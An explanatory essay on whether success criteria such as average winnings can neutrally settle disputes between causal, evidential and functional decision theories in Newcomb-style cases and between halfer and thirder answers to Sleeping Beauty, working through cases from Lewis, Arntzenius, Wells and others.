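# Question-begging success criteria in judging decision theories and anthropic principles

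## The two puzzles, the rival theories and what makes a standard neutral

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Anthropic reasoning concerns what people should believe about their own place in the world, such as what day it is or which of several identical people they are. Each field has a small central puzzle that has long divided competent people. In decision theory it is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sees no consensus coming. In anthropic reasoning it is Sleeping Beauty, which became famous through a paper Adam Elga published in 2000. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), Winkler counted about a hundred articles on it.

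An obvious way out of such a deadlock is to ask which side does better, for example who ends up richer or whose bets pay off. A success criterion is a rule that defines what counts as doing well, and so ranks the rivals. Unfortunately, people on each side tend to propose criteria by which their own side wins, and their opponents then reject both the criterion and the result. It is hard to judge in the abstract whether any criterion avoids this problem, so it helps to work through both puzzles with numbers.

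### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor has already set up the boxes and left. Her predictions about such choices are right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and cares only about money, valuing each dollar equally. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the same figures.

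| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the lower row pays $1,000 more than the upper row. Yet people who choose the upper row nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who choose the lower row nearly always leave with $1,000.

Both of the standard theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility, that is, to average the value of an act's possible outcomes, weighting each by a probability. They differ over the weights. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world S conditional on the act A:

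EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and with these prizes it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs outcomes by what the act would bring about. It has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. David Lewis's is the easiest to use:

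EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. If the agent's probability that the box is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

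An agent who is almost sure that she will two-box should also be almost sure that the predictor foresaw it, so her p is about 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth about $11,000 on both CDT and EDT. The theories differ on one-boxing, the option she won't take, which is worth about $10,000 on CDT and $990,000 on EDT. Evidential and causal decision theorists can therefore agree about everything that will actually happen to this agent and still disagree about whether she chose well. They disagree about which comparison is right, and observing people's choices and payoffs can't settle that.

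Taken alone, the puzzle might make EDT look like the theory for people who want money. A companion case, the smoking lesion, pushes most people the other way. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a hidden lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking gains nothing by abstaining, since abstaining does not remove the lesion. CDT recommends smoking. EDT in its standard form recommends abstaining, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. (Some defenders of EDT have versions on which the agent smokes; those versions two-box as well.)

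Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to recommend one-boxing in the first case and smoking in the second. According to Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent considers which output of her decision function, rather than which physical act, would give the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they show the same sum. So when the agent imagines her decision function returning "one-box", she imagines the prediction changing with it, and the values are again $990,000 and $11,000. The lesion doesn't compute her decision function, so she imagines it unchanged and smokes. The weakness is that logic fixes what a function returns, yet the agent must reason about what would follow if it returned something else. Yudkowsky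 and Soares concede that they have no general account of how to do this. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory a promissory note until somebody supplies one.

Updateless decision theory has the agent choose a policy, which specifies what to do for each observation she might make, and judge it by the probabilities she had before making any of them. Philosophers call this an ex ante judgment, while an ex post judgment uses the information the agent has when she acts. The difference hardly shows in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but it does when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000. An agent who sees two full boxes will take both under CDT, and also under EDT, because she can already see the million and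 her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, because that policy has an ex ante expected value of roughly $990,000, compared with $11,000 for the policy of taking it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat policy selection and reasoning about logical outputs as separate ideas, and a theory can adopt one without the other. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, makes the separation explicit. Choosing whether to weigh acts by evidence or by causes doesn't settle whether to act as one's earlier self would have committed to act, so an evidential decision theorist could answer the second question either way. FDT's inventors prefer a version that also ranges over policies, which is why people often speak of the functional and updateless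 theories together.

### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday some researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and between the two wakings they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first. All the wakings feel alike, and nobody tells her the day. She knew the whole arrangement beforehand. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

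Halfers say 1/2. Her credence was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake whatever happened. They argue that she learns nothing by waking, so her credence should stay the same.

Thirders say Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. In a hundred runs of the experiment, she will wake about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings will follow heads. Halfers reply that about 50 of the hundred tosses land heads. Whether to count wakings, as thirders do, or tosses is very nearly what the two sides disagree about.

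Elga's own argument for 1/3 does not use the tally. Beauty might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If someone told her that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally likely. If someone told her that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and it would be odd to favour one side of a fair coin that has not been tossed. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday, so all three situations have a probability of 1/3.

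Lewis, a halfer, rejected the second step. He gave heads 1/2 and each tails situation 1/4, and accepted that on learning that it is Monday, Beauty must raise heads to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. Double-halfers want her to keep 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, so they must explain why she should not revise her beliefs by the ordinary rule of conditional probability. Thirders also face an awkward consequence, because Beauty gives heads 1/2 on Sunday even though she can foresee that she will give it 1/3 on Monday. Winkler judged in 2017 that the thirders were winning, but doubted that the controversy would ever disappear.

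The two answers correspond to general principles about observers, which Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines as follows. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer takes the probability of each possible world as an outsider would, then reasons within each world as a random member of the observers who actually exist there and belong to a chosen group, the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer reasons as a random member of all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. If each waking counts as an observer, and the reference class contains only the wakings in the experiment, the credences are these:

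| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

(The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work made both terms standard, used "SIA" more narrowly; Armstrong's SIA is what he would call SIA and SSA combined.)

Stated this way, the principles also apply to cases that don't involve sleep or amnesia. Suppose that a machine creates one person on heads and 999 identical people on tails, each in a sealed room. Someone who wakes up in such a room should give heads a credence of 1/2 on SSA and 1/1,000 on SIA. SSA's answer also depends on the reference class. If Beauty's class includes a thousand bystanders from outside the original experiment, and she conditions on being inside the experiment, SSA gives heads a credence of almost exactly 1/3. SIA's answer doesn't depend on the choice of class, provided the class includes every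 situation she might be in.

### Begging the question

Two friends argue over who is the better runner, a sprinter or a marathon runner. One proposes to settle it with a 100-metre race. Although the race is open to both athletes, the stopwatch is accurate and everybody can read the result, the friend who backs the marathon runner has no reason to accept it, because the choice of distance decided it in advance. The proposal begs the question because it assumes the disputed point, so it can persuade only people who already accept that point. If the friends had first agreed that they needed somebody to carry a message to a village 20 miles away, a race over that distance would have been a good test.

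Each side of the decision theory dispute has accused the other of begging the question. When one-boxers point out that they end up richer, causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this reply can't by itself count against a new theory, since the rationality of one-boxing is exactly what is at issue. MacAskill objects that calling FDT superior because it gets more utility in the classic cases also begs the question, since causal decision theorists say that two-boxing gets more expected utility. Both complaints seem fair to me, and they are compatible.

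A neutral success criterion in a dispute must meet three conditions. It must rank at least one rival above another. People must be able to apply it without first taking a side. And every side, including the one that loses, must have reason to care about the verdict.

The ranking test rules out some respectable standards. CDT, EDT and FDT all maximize expected utility, so requiring a theory to do so doesn't rank them. A theorem by James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, covers both CDT and EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it covers FDT too. Requiring Beauty's credences to obey the laws of probability doesn't rank the rival answers either, since both rows of the table above add up to 1. Success in everyday life doesn't help much, because the three decision theories assign the same value to any act that is correlated only with the things it causes, and so they do equally well in such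 choices.

"Prefer the theory with the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem" does produce a ranking, but it fails as a criterion because the choice of weights used to calculate expected utility decides which theory wins. With EDT's weights, one-boxing wins by $979,000, while with CDT's weights, two-boxing wins by $1,000.

A standard can also rank the rival theories and be easy to apply without giving anyone a reason to accept its ranking. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", on which the agent takes whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor pays a fortune to followers of that rule and punishes everyone else, the followers will end up richest, but no one would adopt the theory for that reason. Causal decision theorists answer the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which appeals to one-boxers' winnings, by saying that Newcomb's problem is much the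 same sort of contest. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it differs because Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice she foresees, not to the reasoning behind it.

Whether a standard is neutral depends on the dispute. Ordinary success is a fine standard for judging between CDT and the alphabetical rule, which does badly in most situations by anyone's measure, but it doesn't help decide between CDT and EDT.

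### What makes a choice rational, and what method to follow

A success criterion can score either a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure, and people easily confuse the two. A criterion of rightness states what makes a choice rational, while a decision procedure is a method to follow or to build into an agent. MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play poorly and would do better with rules of thumb such as keeping the queen back early on.

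In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition and the best act differ even for a convinced causal decision theorist. Suppose she hears about the boxes a week before the predictor studies her. Training herself into a reliable one-boxer would cause the predictor to fill the box, so by CDT's formula the training is worth about $990,000, against $11,000 for staying as she is, and she should train. Once the prediction is in, however, CDT still rates one-boxing $1,000 worse than two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a way of reconciling the camps, because it makes cultivating the disposition rational and performing the act it produces irrational.

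Yudkowsky and Soares reject the reconciliation. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though already bound. MacAskill thinks they are mostly asking which procedure is best for an agent to run, while CDT and EDT are proposals about which acts are right, so the theories are not really competitors. A 2026 LessWrong essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, goes further and declares that decision theory is not about desirable dispositions or how to program an AI. One reader retorted that the essayist was welcome to "define your way to victory".

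The retort is a good one. Defining "rational" to cover only acts in the agent's present circumstances rules out FDT before anyone has argued against it, and defining it to cover only procedures that recommend themselves does the same to CDT. But the distinction between acts and procedures is real. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists could all agree that it is better to arrive at the boxes as a predictable one-boxer and still disagree as much as before over whether one-boxing is the rational act.

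Sleeping Beauty has a similar gap. Winkler points out that whatever her credence on waking, Beauty can work out the best betting strategy for the whole experiment and follow it, so a profitable plan does not by itself identify the correct credence. Armstrong connects the two puzzles by pointing out that Beauty's decision to accept a bet also depends on whether she treats her choice on one waking as evidence about her choice on the other. An evidential decision theorist who uses SSA will generally make the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA, so nobody could tell from Beauty's choices alone which of the two she was.

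## Average winnings as the test of a decision theory

The "why ain'cha rich?" argument takes its name from a taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? With the figures used above, it has five steps:

1. People who take one box end up with $990,000 on average.
2. People who take both boxes end up with $11,000 on average.
3. One-boxers therefore end up much richer on average.
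4. The agent knows this before she chooses.
5. It is therefore irrational for her to take both boxes.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, so the argument, if it works, refutes CDT too. (Some writers put $10,990 in the second step. They give a two-boxer whom the predictor misjudged $1,000,000, leaving out the $1,000 in the clear box.)

The first two steps require the predictor to be accurate. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Nozick originally said only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't establish what anyone actually wins. To fix this, Greene stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the objective chances, which removes the effect of false beliefs. Writers who discuss average winnings need a stipulation like this. Causal decision theorists don't object to it, and they also accept the fourth step. Lewis, writing on behalf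 of two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), said that they knew what to expect and did not claim to be surprised.

The fifth step follows from the first four only with a further premise linking average winnings to rationality. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a defence of EDT by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price that states this premise: if everyone knows that a strategy will do better on average, it is rational to play it. This is false as a general rule. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post with the same title as Lewis's article, points out that people who fly first class are on average much richer than people who fly economy, and everybody knows it, but no decision theory advises a poor traveller to get rich by buying a first-class ticket. One-boxers therefore have to explain why the average matters in Newcomb's problem when it doesn't matter in choosing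 a plane ticket.

### The two-boxer's reply

Lewis answered the taunt by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, the opaque box was empty, and the most they could get was $1,000. A one-boxer who found the million could have had $1,001,000. Lewis added that the riches "were reserved for the irrational", and quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", since the money goes into the box before the choice and the choice doesn't cause it.

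James Joyce illustrates the reply with a story. Rachel takes the $1,000 and stays poor, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, but that she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, whose motto is that "rational agents should WIN", rejects this answer. Yudkowsky argues that it is reasonable to envy someone's genes but not a mere choice, because anyone is free to make the same choice. He also warns against defining the winner as someone other than the person with the money, since people who jump off cliffs could then complain that people who stay on top have an unfair advantage.

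The cliff example works because jumping causes the fall. Whether Irene's million is part of her choice or part of the situation in which she made it is what Rachel and Yudkowsky disagree about, so neither can use an answer to that question against the other. (*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* attacks the reply from another direction. It argues that nobody can plead lack of opportunity here who also accepts the usual account of Frankfurt cases, in which a hidden controller stands ready to stop a person from choosing otherwise but never has to step in.)

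The word "irrational" is also a problem in the two-boxer's reply. Greene, like Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality. Greene takes Lewis, Gibbard and Harper to mean only that the act the predictor rewards happens to be irrational, which one-boxers deny. Greene argues that if causal decision theorists think acts should be judged by their effects, they should simply accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem, without suggesting that the predictor is hostile to reason. That seems right, and accepting it does little harm to their position, because Lewis's point about what was in the box when the two-boxers chose doesn't depend on calling anybody irrational.

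### Can a predictor punish followers of EDT?

Lewis hoped that one-boxers and two-boxers might both accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. Perhaps a good enough predictor could make any kind of rationality unprofitable. If so, one-boxers would have to admit that ending up poor doesn't prove a choice irrational. To test this, he imagined that the predictor instead announces that she will leave the million only if she predicts the choice that is irrational according to EDT, whichever that is. If neither choice is irrational according to EDT, she leaves nothing.

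Let *a* be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and *b* her probability that it is there if she takes both. By EDT's formula, one-boxing is worth *a* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better exactly when *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

- If *a* is less than *b* + 0.001, EDT condemns one-boxing. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so *a* should be about 1 and *b* about 0, which contradicts the assumption.
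- If *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001, EDT condemns two-boxing. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, so *a* should be about 0 and *b* about 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If the two are equal, EDT condemns neither choice and the predictor never leaves the million. Both probabilities should then be 0, but *a* was supposed to exceed *b* by 0.001.

So the predictor can't make this announcement, be believed and keep her word, because EDT recommends whichever choice the agent believes comes with a million. Some people objected that an evidential agent might reason, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million, so I should take both boxes." Lewis replied that someone still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do, so she can't start from that premise.

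EDT's apparent advantage here comes from its own definition. No predictor can foreseeably punish its followers in this way, as the ordinary Newcomb predictor punishes followers of CDT, because EDT ranks acts by what the agent should expect if she performs them. Nobody can make her expect less from the act it ranks highest than from any other. CDT also has a guarantee, which is that no predictor can make two-boxing pay less than one-boxing would have paid with the same box contents. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, remark that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own sense of optimality.

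Lewis concluded, with regret, that the moral about rewarded irrationality was just more two-boxer doctrine, and called the result a standoff. His proof means that two-boxers have no neutral excuse for being poor, but it doesn't give one-boxers a neutral reason to think that being poor shows a mistake. The proof also applies only to what the agent expects when she chooses, so she might still foreseeably do badly in another sense if she learns something first.

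### Transparent boxes and baseball bets

That happens when both boxes are transparent. Followers of EDT and CDT then average $11,000, as shown above, while people who would leave the visible $1,000 average about $990,000. Gibbard and Harper had already described such a case, in which the subject opens the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the $1,000.

Philosophers draw opposite lessons from the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls people who leave the visible money insane, and thinks their wealth obviously doesn't make them more rational than anyone else. Greene concludes instead that EDT's success in the standard problem doesn't generalize, and that a better theory would get rich in both versions. An evidential decision theorist who sides with Arntzenius needs to explain why being poor doesn't count against her. She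 could say that once she has seen an empty box, there is no million for her to take, but that is very close to what Lewis said about the closed box.

Arntzenius also describes a case in which EDT does worse than CDT. Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is sure that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets. Backing the Yankees wins her $1 if they win and loses her $2 if they don't. Backing the Red Sox wins her $2 if they win and loses her $1 if they don't. Without further information, the Yankees are clearly the better bet:

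Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Just before Mary chooses, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she follows EDT and hears she will win, she values the Red Sox bet at $2 and the Yankees bet at $1. If she hears she will lose, she values them at −$1 and −$2. Either way she backs the Red Sox, so over a hundred games she can expect to lose $70. A follower of CDT who weighs the bets by how likely she thinks each team is to win ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to make $70.

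Newcomb's problem turns out to have the same structure:

| Choice | In the lucky group | In the unlucky group | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 (box full) | $0 (box empty) | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (box full) | $1,000 (box empty) | $11,000 |
| Back the Red Sox | $2 (told "win") | −$1 (told "lose") | −$0.70 |
| Back the Yankees | $1 (told "win") | −$2 (told "lose") | $0.70 |

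Two-boxing pays more than one-boxing in each group but has the lower average, because most two-boxers are in the unlucky group. Backing the Red Sox pays more than backing the Yankees in each group and has the lower average for the same reason. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favors the option with the higher average (last column), and CDT favors the option that pays more in each group (first two columns). In the baseball case, the two theories swap criteria. Neither side is inconsistent, though. An evidential decision theorist can say that Mary, unlike the agent facing a closed box, knows which group she is in. A causal decision theorist can say that whether Mary wins depends partly on which team she backs, while nobody can affect what is already in the box.

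Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make two objections. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons that go back to Michael Dummett's discussion of whether someone could coherently believe that a present act brings about a past event. Dummett concluded, roughly, that the belief is incoherent if the person can find out before acting whether the event happened. Mary's position is peculiar because, once she has heard that she will lose, the Yankees will win if she backs the Red Sox and lose if she backs the Yankees. A choice that is supposed to be hers is then perfectly correlated with the result of a baseball game she can't influence.

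Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts. Mary's average of −$0.70 combines bets she placed after hearing good news with those she placed after hearing bad news, although she always knows which news she has heard. This objection is sensible, but a two-boxer can make a similar one about the $990,000, which combines people with full boxes and people with empty ones.

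Another weakness of the case is that Arntzenius has to assume that the causal bettor has no opinion about which bet she will choose. If she expected to back the Yankees and then heard that she would lose, she would infer that the Yankees were going to lose and would want to switch. Isaacs and Levinstein also find it odd to rely on predictions about whether a bet will win, and on an argument that applies only in the long run.

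Schwarz reports that Ahmed later answered both the transparent boxes and the baseball bets by saying that what is foreseeable depends on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Whatever she does, someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting a million, and someone who has heard that she will win can foresee winning $2 on the Red Sox and only $1 on the Yankees. In this sense EDT never does foreseeably worse. Schwarz grants this, but points out that EDT maximizes exactly the expected payoff of an act on the agent's evidence when she chooses, calculated with ordinary conditional probabilities. On this reading, the "why ain'cha rich?" argument has EDT as one of its premises.

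### Paying for worse news

Lewis also accused EDT of an irrational policy of managing the news that "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for the charge, since FDT also recommends one-boxing, for reasons other than its being good news.

Isaacs and Levinstein first consider an agent who will see the contents of the boxes before choosing unless she pays $1 to keep them hidden. If she follows EDT, she knows she would take both boxes after seeing inside, whatever she saw. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000 if she looks and $989,999 if she pays not to, so she pays. They don't think this is very damaging to EDT, because paying the dollar stops her from later making a choice she would now regret.

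They then describe a case without that excuse. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will release John on heads or torture him on tails. Before he learns his fate, they show him a light in each of two rounds. After heads, each light has a 90% probability of being green, and after tails, a 90% probability of being red. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and must decide whether to pay.

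Paying does nothing to the coin. But if John is the sort of person who pays, the light he is looking at might be red only because he rigged it in the first round, and then it is weaker evidence of tails. From the probabilities in the paper, one can work out what to expect from 200 prisoners when 100 tosses land each way:

| | Prisoners tortured | Red lights before torture | Red lights before release | Share of red lights before torture |
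|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 100 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everyone pays on red | 100 | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

John should think his chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does. That difference is worth far more than a dollar to someone who badly wants to avoid torture, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, because neither John's act nor the output of his decision procedure affects the coin.

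These numbers depend on how John reasons about which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that he may learn only that he sees red at least once, which would make his chance of torture about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. The 90% and 86.7% then follow on all the main views about such cases. They acknowledge that EDT might avoid the result by requiring choices to be ratifiable, meaning that a choice must still look best once the agent is sure of making it, but they reject this requirement because it sometimes forbids every option.

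The payers are just as likely to be tortured as anyone else, and they are poorer. They see more red lights per person, which makes each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that "why ain'cha rich?" here counts against EDT. Their case is stronger than the baseball bets because it needs no strange predictor and because, before the first light came on, even John, who follows EDT, would have preferred a policy of not paying. A defender of EDT could still repeat Ahmed's answer that, on the evidence John has when he sees red, paying does come with a lower chance of torture. But she would then be calling the payers' policy foreseeably better even though it leaves them with the same risk and less money. That is hard to believe, but the reason is the intuition that one shouldn't pay merely to make bad news less alarming.

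### A prize that changes the winner

Weatherson has a case in which average winnings favour one theory or the other depending on a prize that neither theory uses to make the disputed choice. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin but has predicted the player's whole strategy almost perfectly, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The player receives these payoffs:

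| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, "Down" | 44 | 0 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT expects the demon to have foreseen whatever she says. If she says "Down", the demon can tell that the coin landed tails, and she gets 44. If she says "Up" after both results, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and she gets 34 on average. So she says "Down", and over many games she averages 42, because she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails.

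Causal decision theorists disagree about the choice after tails, but on a version of CDT that Dmitri Gallow defends, the player says "Up" again. The demon then always has to guess, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40) ÷ 4 = 127. If average winnings are the test, Gallow's theory wins easily.

If the prize of 400 is reduced to 50, neither theory changes its advice, because the player can win this prize only after heads, where both still recommend "Up". But a follower of EDT now averages more than a follower of Gallow's theory, 42 compared with 39.5. The two players disagree only about what to say after tails, where the possible outcomes haven't changed. Weatherson concludes that average winnings show which theory a player would have done best to adopt at the start. EDT judges each choice by what can still happen, so he argues that its defenders can't coherently appeal to average winnings.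 He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can.

### Which average counts

The dispute is therefore about the unstated premise between the fourth and fifth steps. Both sides accept that one-boxers are predictably richer, but they disagree about which people to compare. Averaging over everyone who faces a closed box favours one-boxing, while comparing people whose boxes have the same contents, and who so had equal opportunities, favours two-boxing. Grouping people by what they know when they choose favours EDT in all the cases above, and ignoring what they can see in transparent boxes favours FDT. Schwarz prefers to hold fixed whatever the agent can't control, but admits to having no justification for this that doesn't beg the question, and says that nobody else has one either.

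Average winnings pass the ranking test in any single problem, although the order of the theories changes from one problem to another. They fail the second test because nobody can calculate the average until someone has chosen the group, and in these cases choosing the group amounts to choosing the theory. They do better on the third test than they might seem to, because causal decision theorists also want money and agree that before the prediction it would pay to become a one-boxer. But causal decision theorists deny that this tells them how to choose afterwards. Greene answers by using winnings to judge whole decision theories instead of single acts, which needs a separate argument.

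Average winnings are a good test when the rival theories agree on which group to average over. Without the predictor's announcements, EDT and CDT both recommend backing the Yankees. Under either theory, an average loss of 70 cents a game would count against someone with Mary's beliefs who kept backing the Red Sox.

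## Comparing choosers who had the same opportunities

Causal decision theorists can accept that winnings show who chose well, as long as everyone in the comparison had the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) argues for this condition with a story about eye colour. Two people, Blue and Green, face the usual two boxes once a month. The day before, an observer looks at each of them and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the person has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes only the opaque box, while Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 a month and Green $1,000, but Blue could have had $1,000 more every time, and Green could not have done any better.

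Followers of EDT agree that Blue chooses badly. Blue and Green know the colour of their own eyes, so their choices give them no new evidence about what the observer saw, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for those with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On this account, one-boxers get rich because of the property, just as Blue gets rich because of blue eyes. Wells treats the "why ain'cha rich?" argument as an inference to the best explanation and says it fails because unequal opportunities explain the one-boxers' wealth better than good judgment does.

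That will convince only people who already think the two cases are alike. Green learns nothing about her eyes by choosing, but someone facing Newcomb's predictor doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is excellent evidence about it. Evidential decision theorists consider this difference decisive, while causal decision theorists consider it irrelevant because she can't change yesterday's brain scan any more than the colour of her eyes.

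### A fair game that followers of EDT lose

Wells also tries to show that EDT does worse in a game that gives everyone the same opportunities. The basic version has no predictor. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box on heads or a $4,000 invoice on tails. The player must accept the box, but she can either take it for free or buy it for $3,000. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who buy it lose $2,000. No one would blame the buyers' losses on a lack of opportunity.

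Wells then adds a predictor and a light. Once the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor foresees whether the player will buy it and sets the light as follows:

| | Box holds the check | Box holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts "take it for free" | Light on | On or off by a coin toss |
| She predicts "buy it" | On or off by a coin toss | Light off |

The player can look at the light at no cost before she chooses, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, EDT values the two options like this:

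| What the player has seen | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If the player buys the box, the predictor must have foreseen it, and then the light can be on only if the box holds the check. Buying therefore yields a certain $3,000, which is the $6,000 check minus the $3,000 price. If she takes the box for free, the light would always be on when the box holds a check and half the time when it holds an invoice, so the chance of a check is 2/3 and the average payoff is $2,667. Similar reasoning favours buying when the light is off.

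A follower of EDT who looks will therefore buy the box whatever she sees, although before looking she thinks buying is $3,000 worse. She can foresee this, so she pays the fee and takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light and then takes the box for free whatever she sees, because buying costs $3,000 and doesn't change what is inside. She gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that each player makes the same choices as before when the predictor is 99% accurate, and he rejects EDT.

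Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (*Mind*, 2020), where he denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

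As Weatherson explains the objection, when the two players decide whether to look, one knows that she will later follow EDT and the other knows that she will later follow CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen if they look, so they don't face the same decision. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this objection, although they reject EDT. Weatherson does not, because in Newcomb's problem, too, one-boxers think that their opaque box is full and two-boxers think that theirs is empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT is unfair too.

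Weatherson's answer succeeds against anyone who wants to keep the original argument and reject Wells's. Ahmed is right, though, that the follower of EDT pays the fee only because of what she believes about her later choice. If she were sure that she would take the box for free after looking, EDT would tell her to look. But she could be sure of that only if she expected to stop following EDT.

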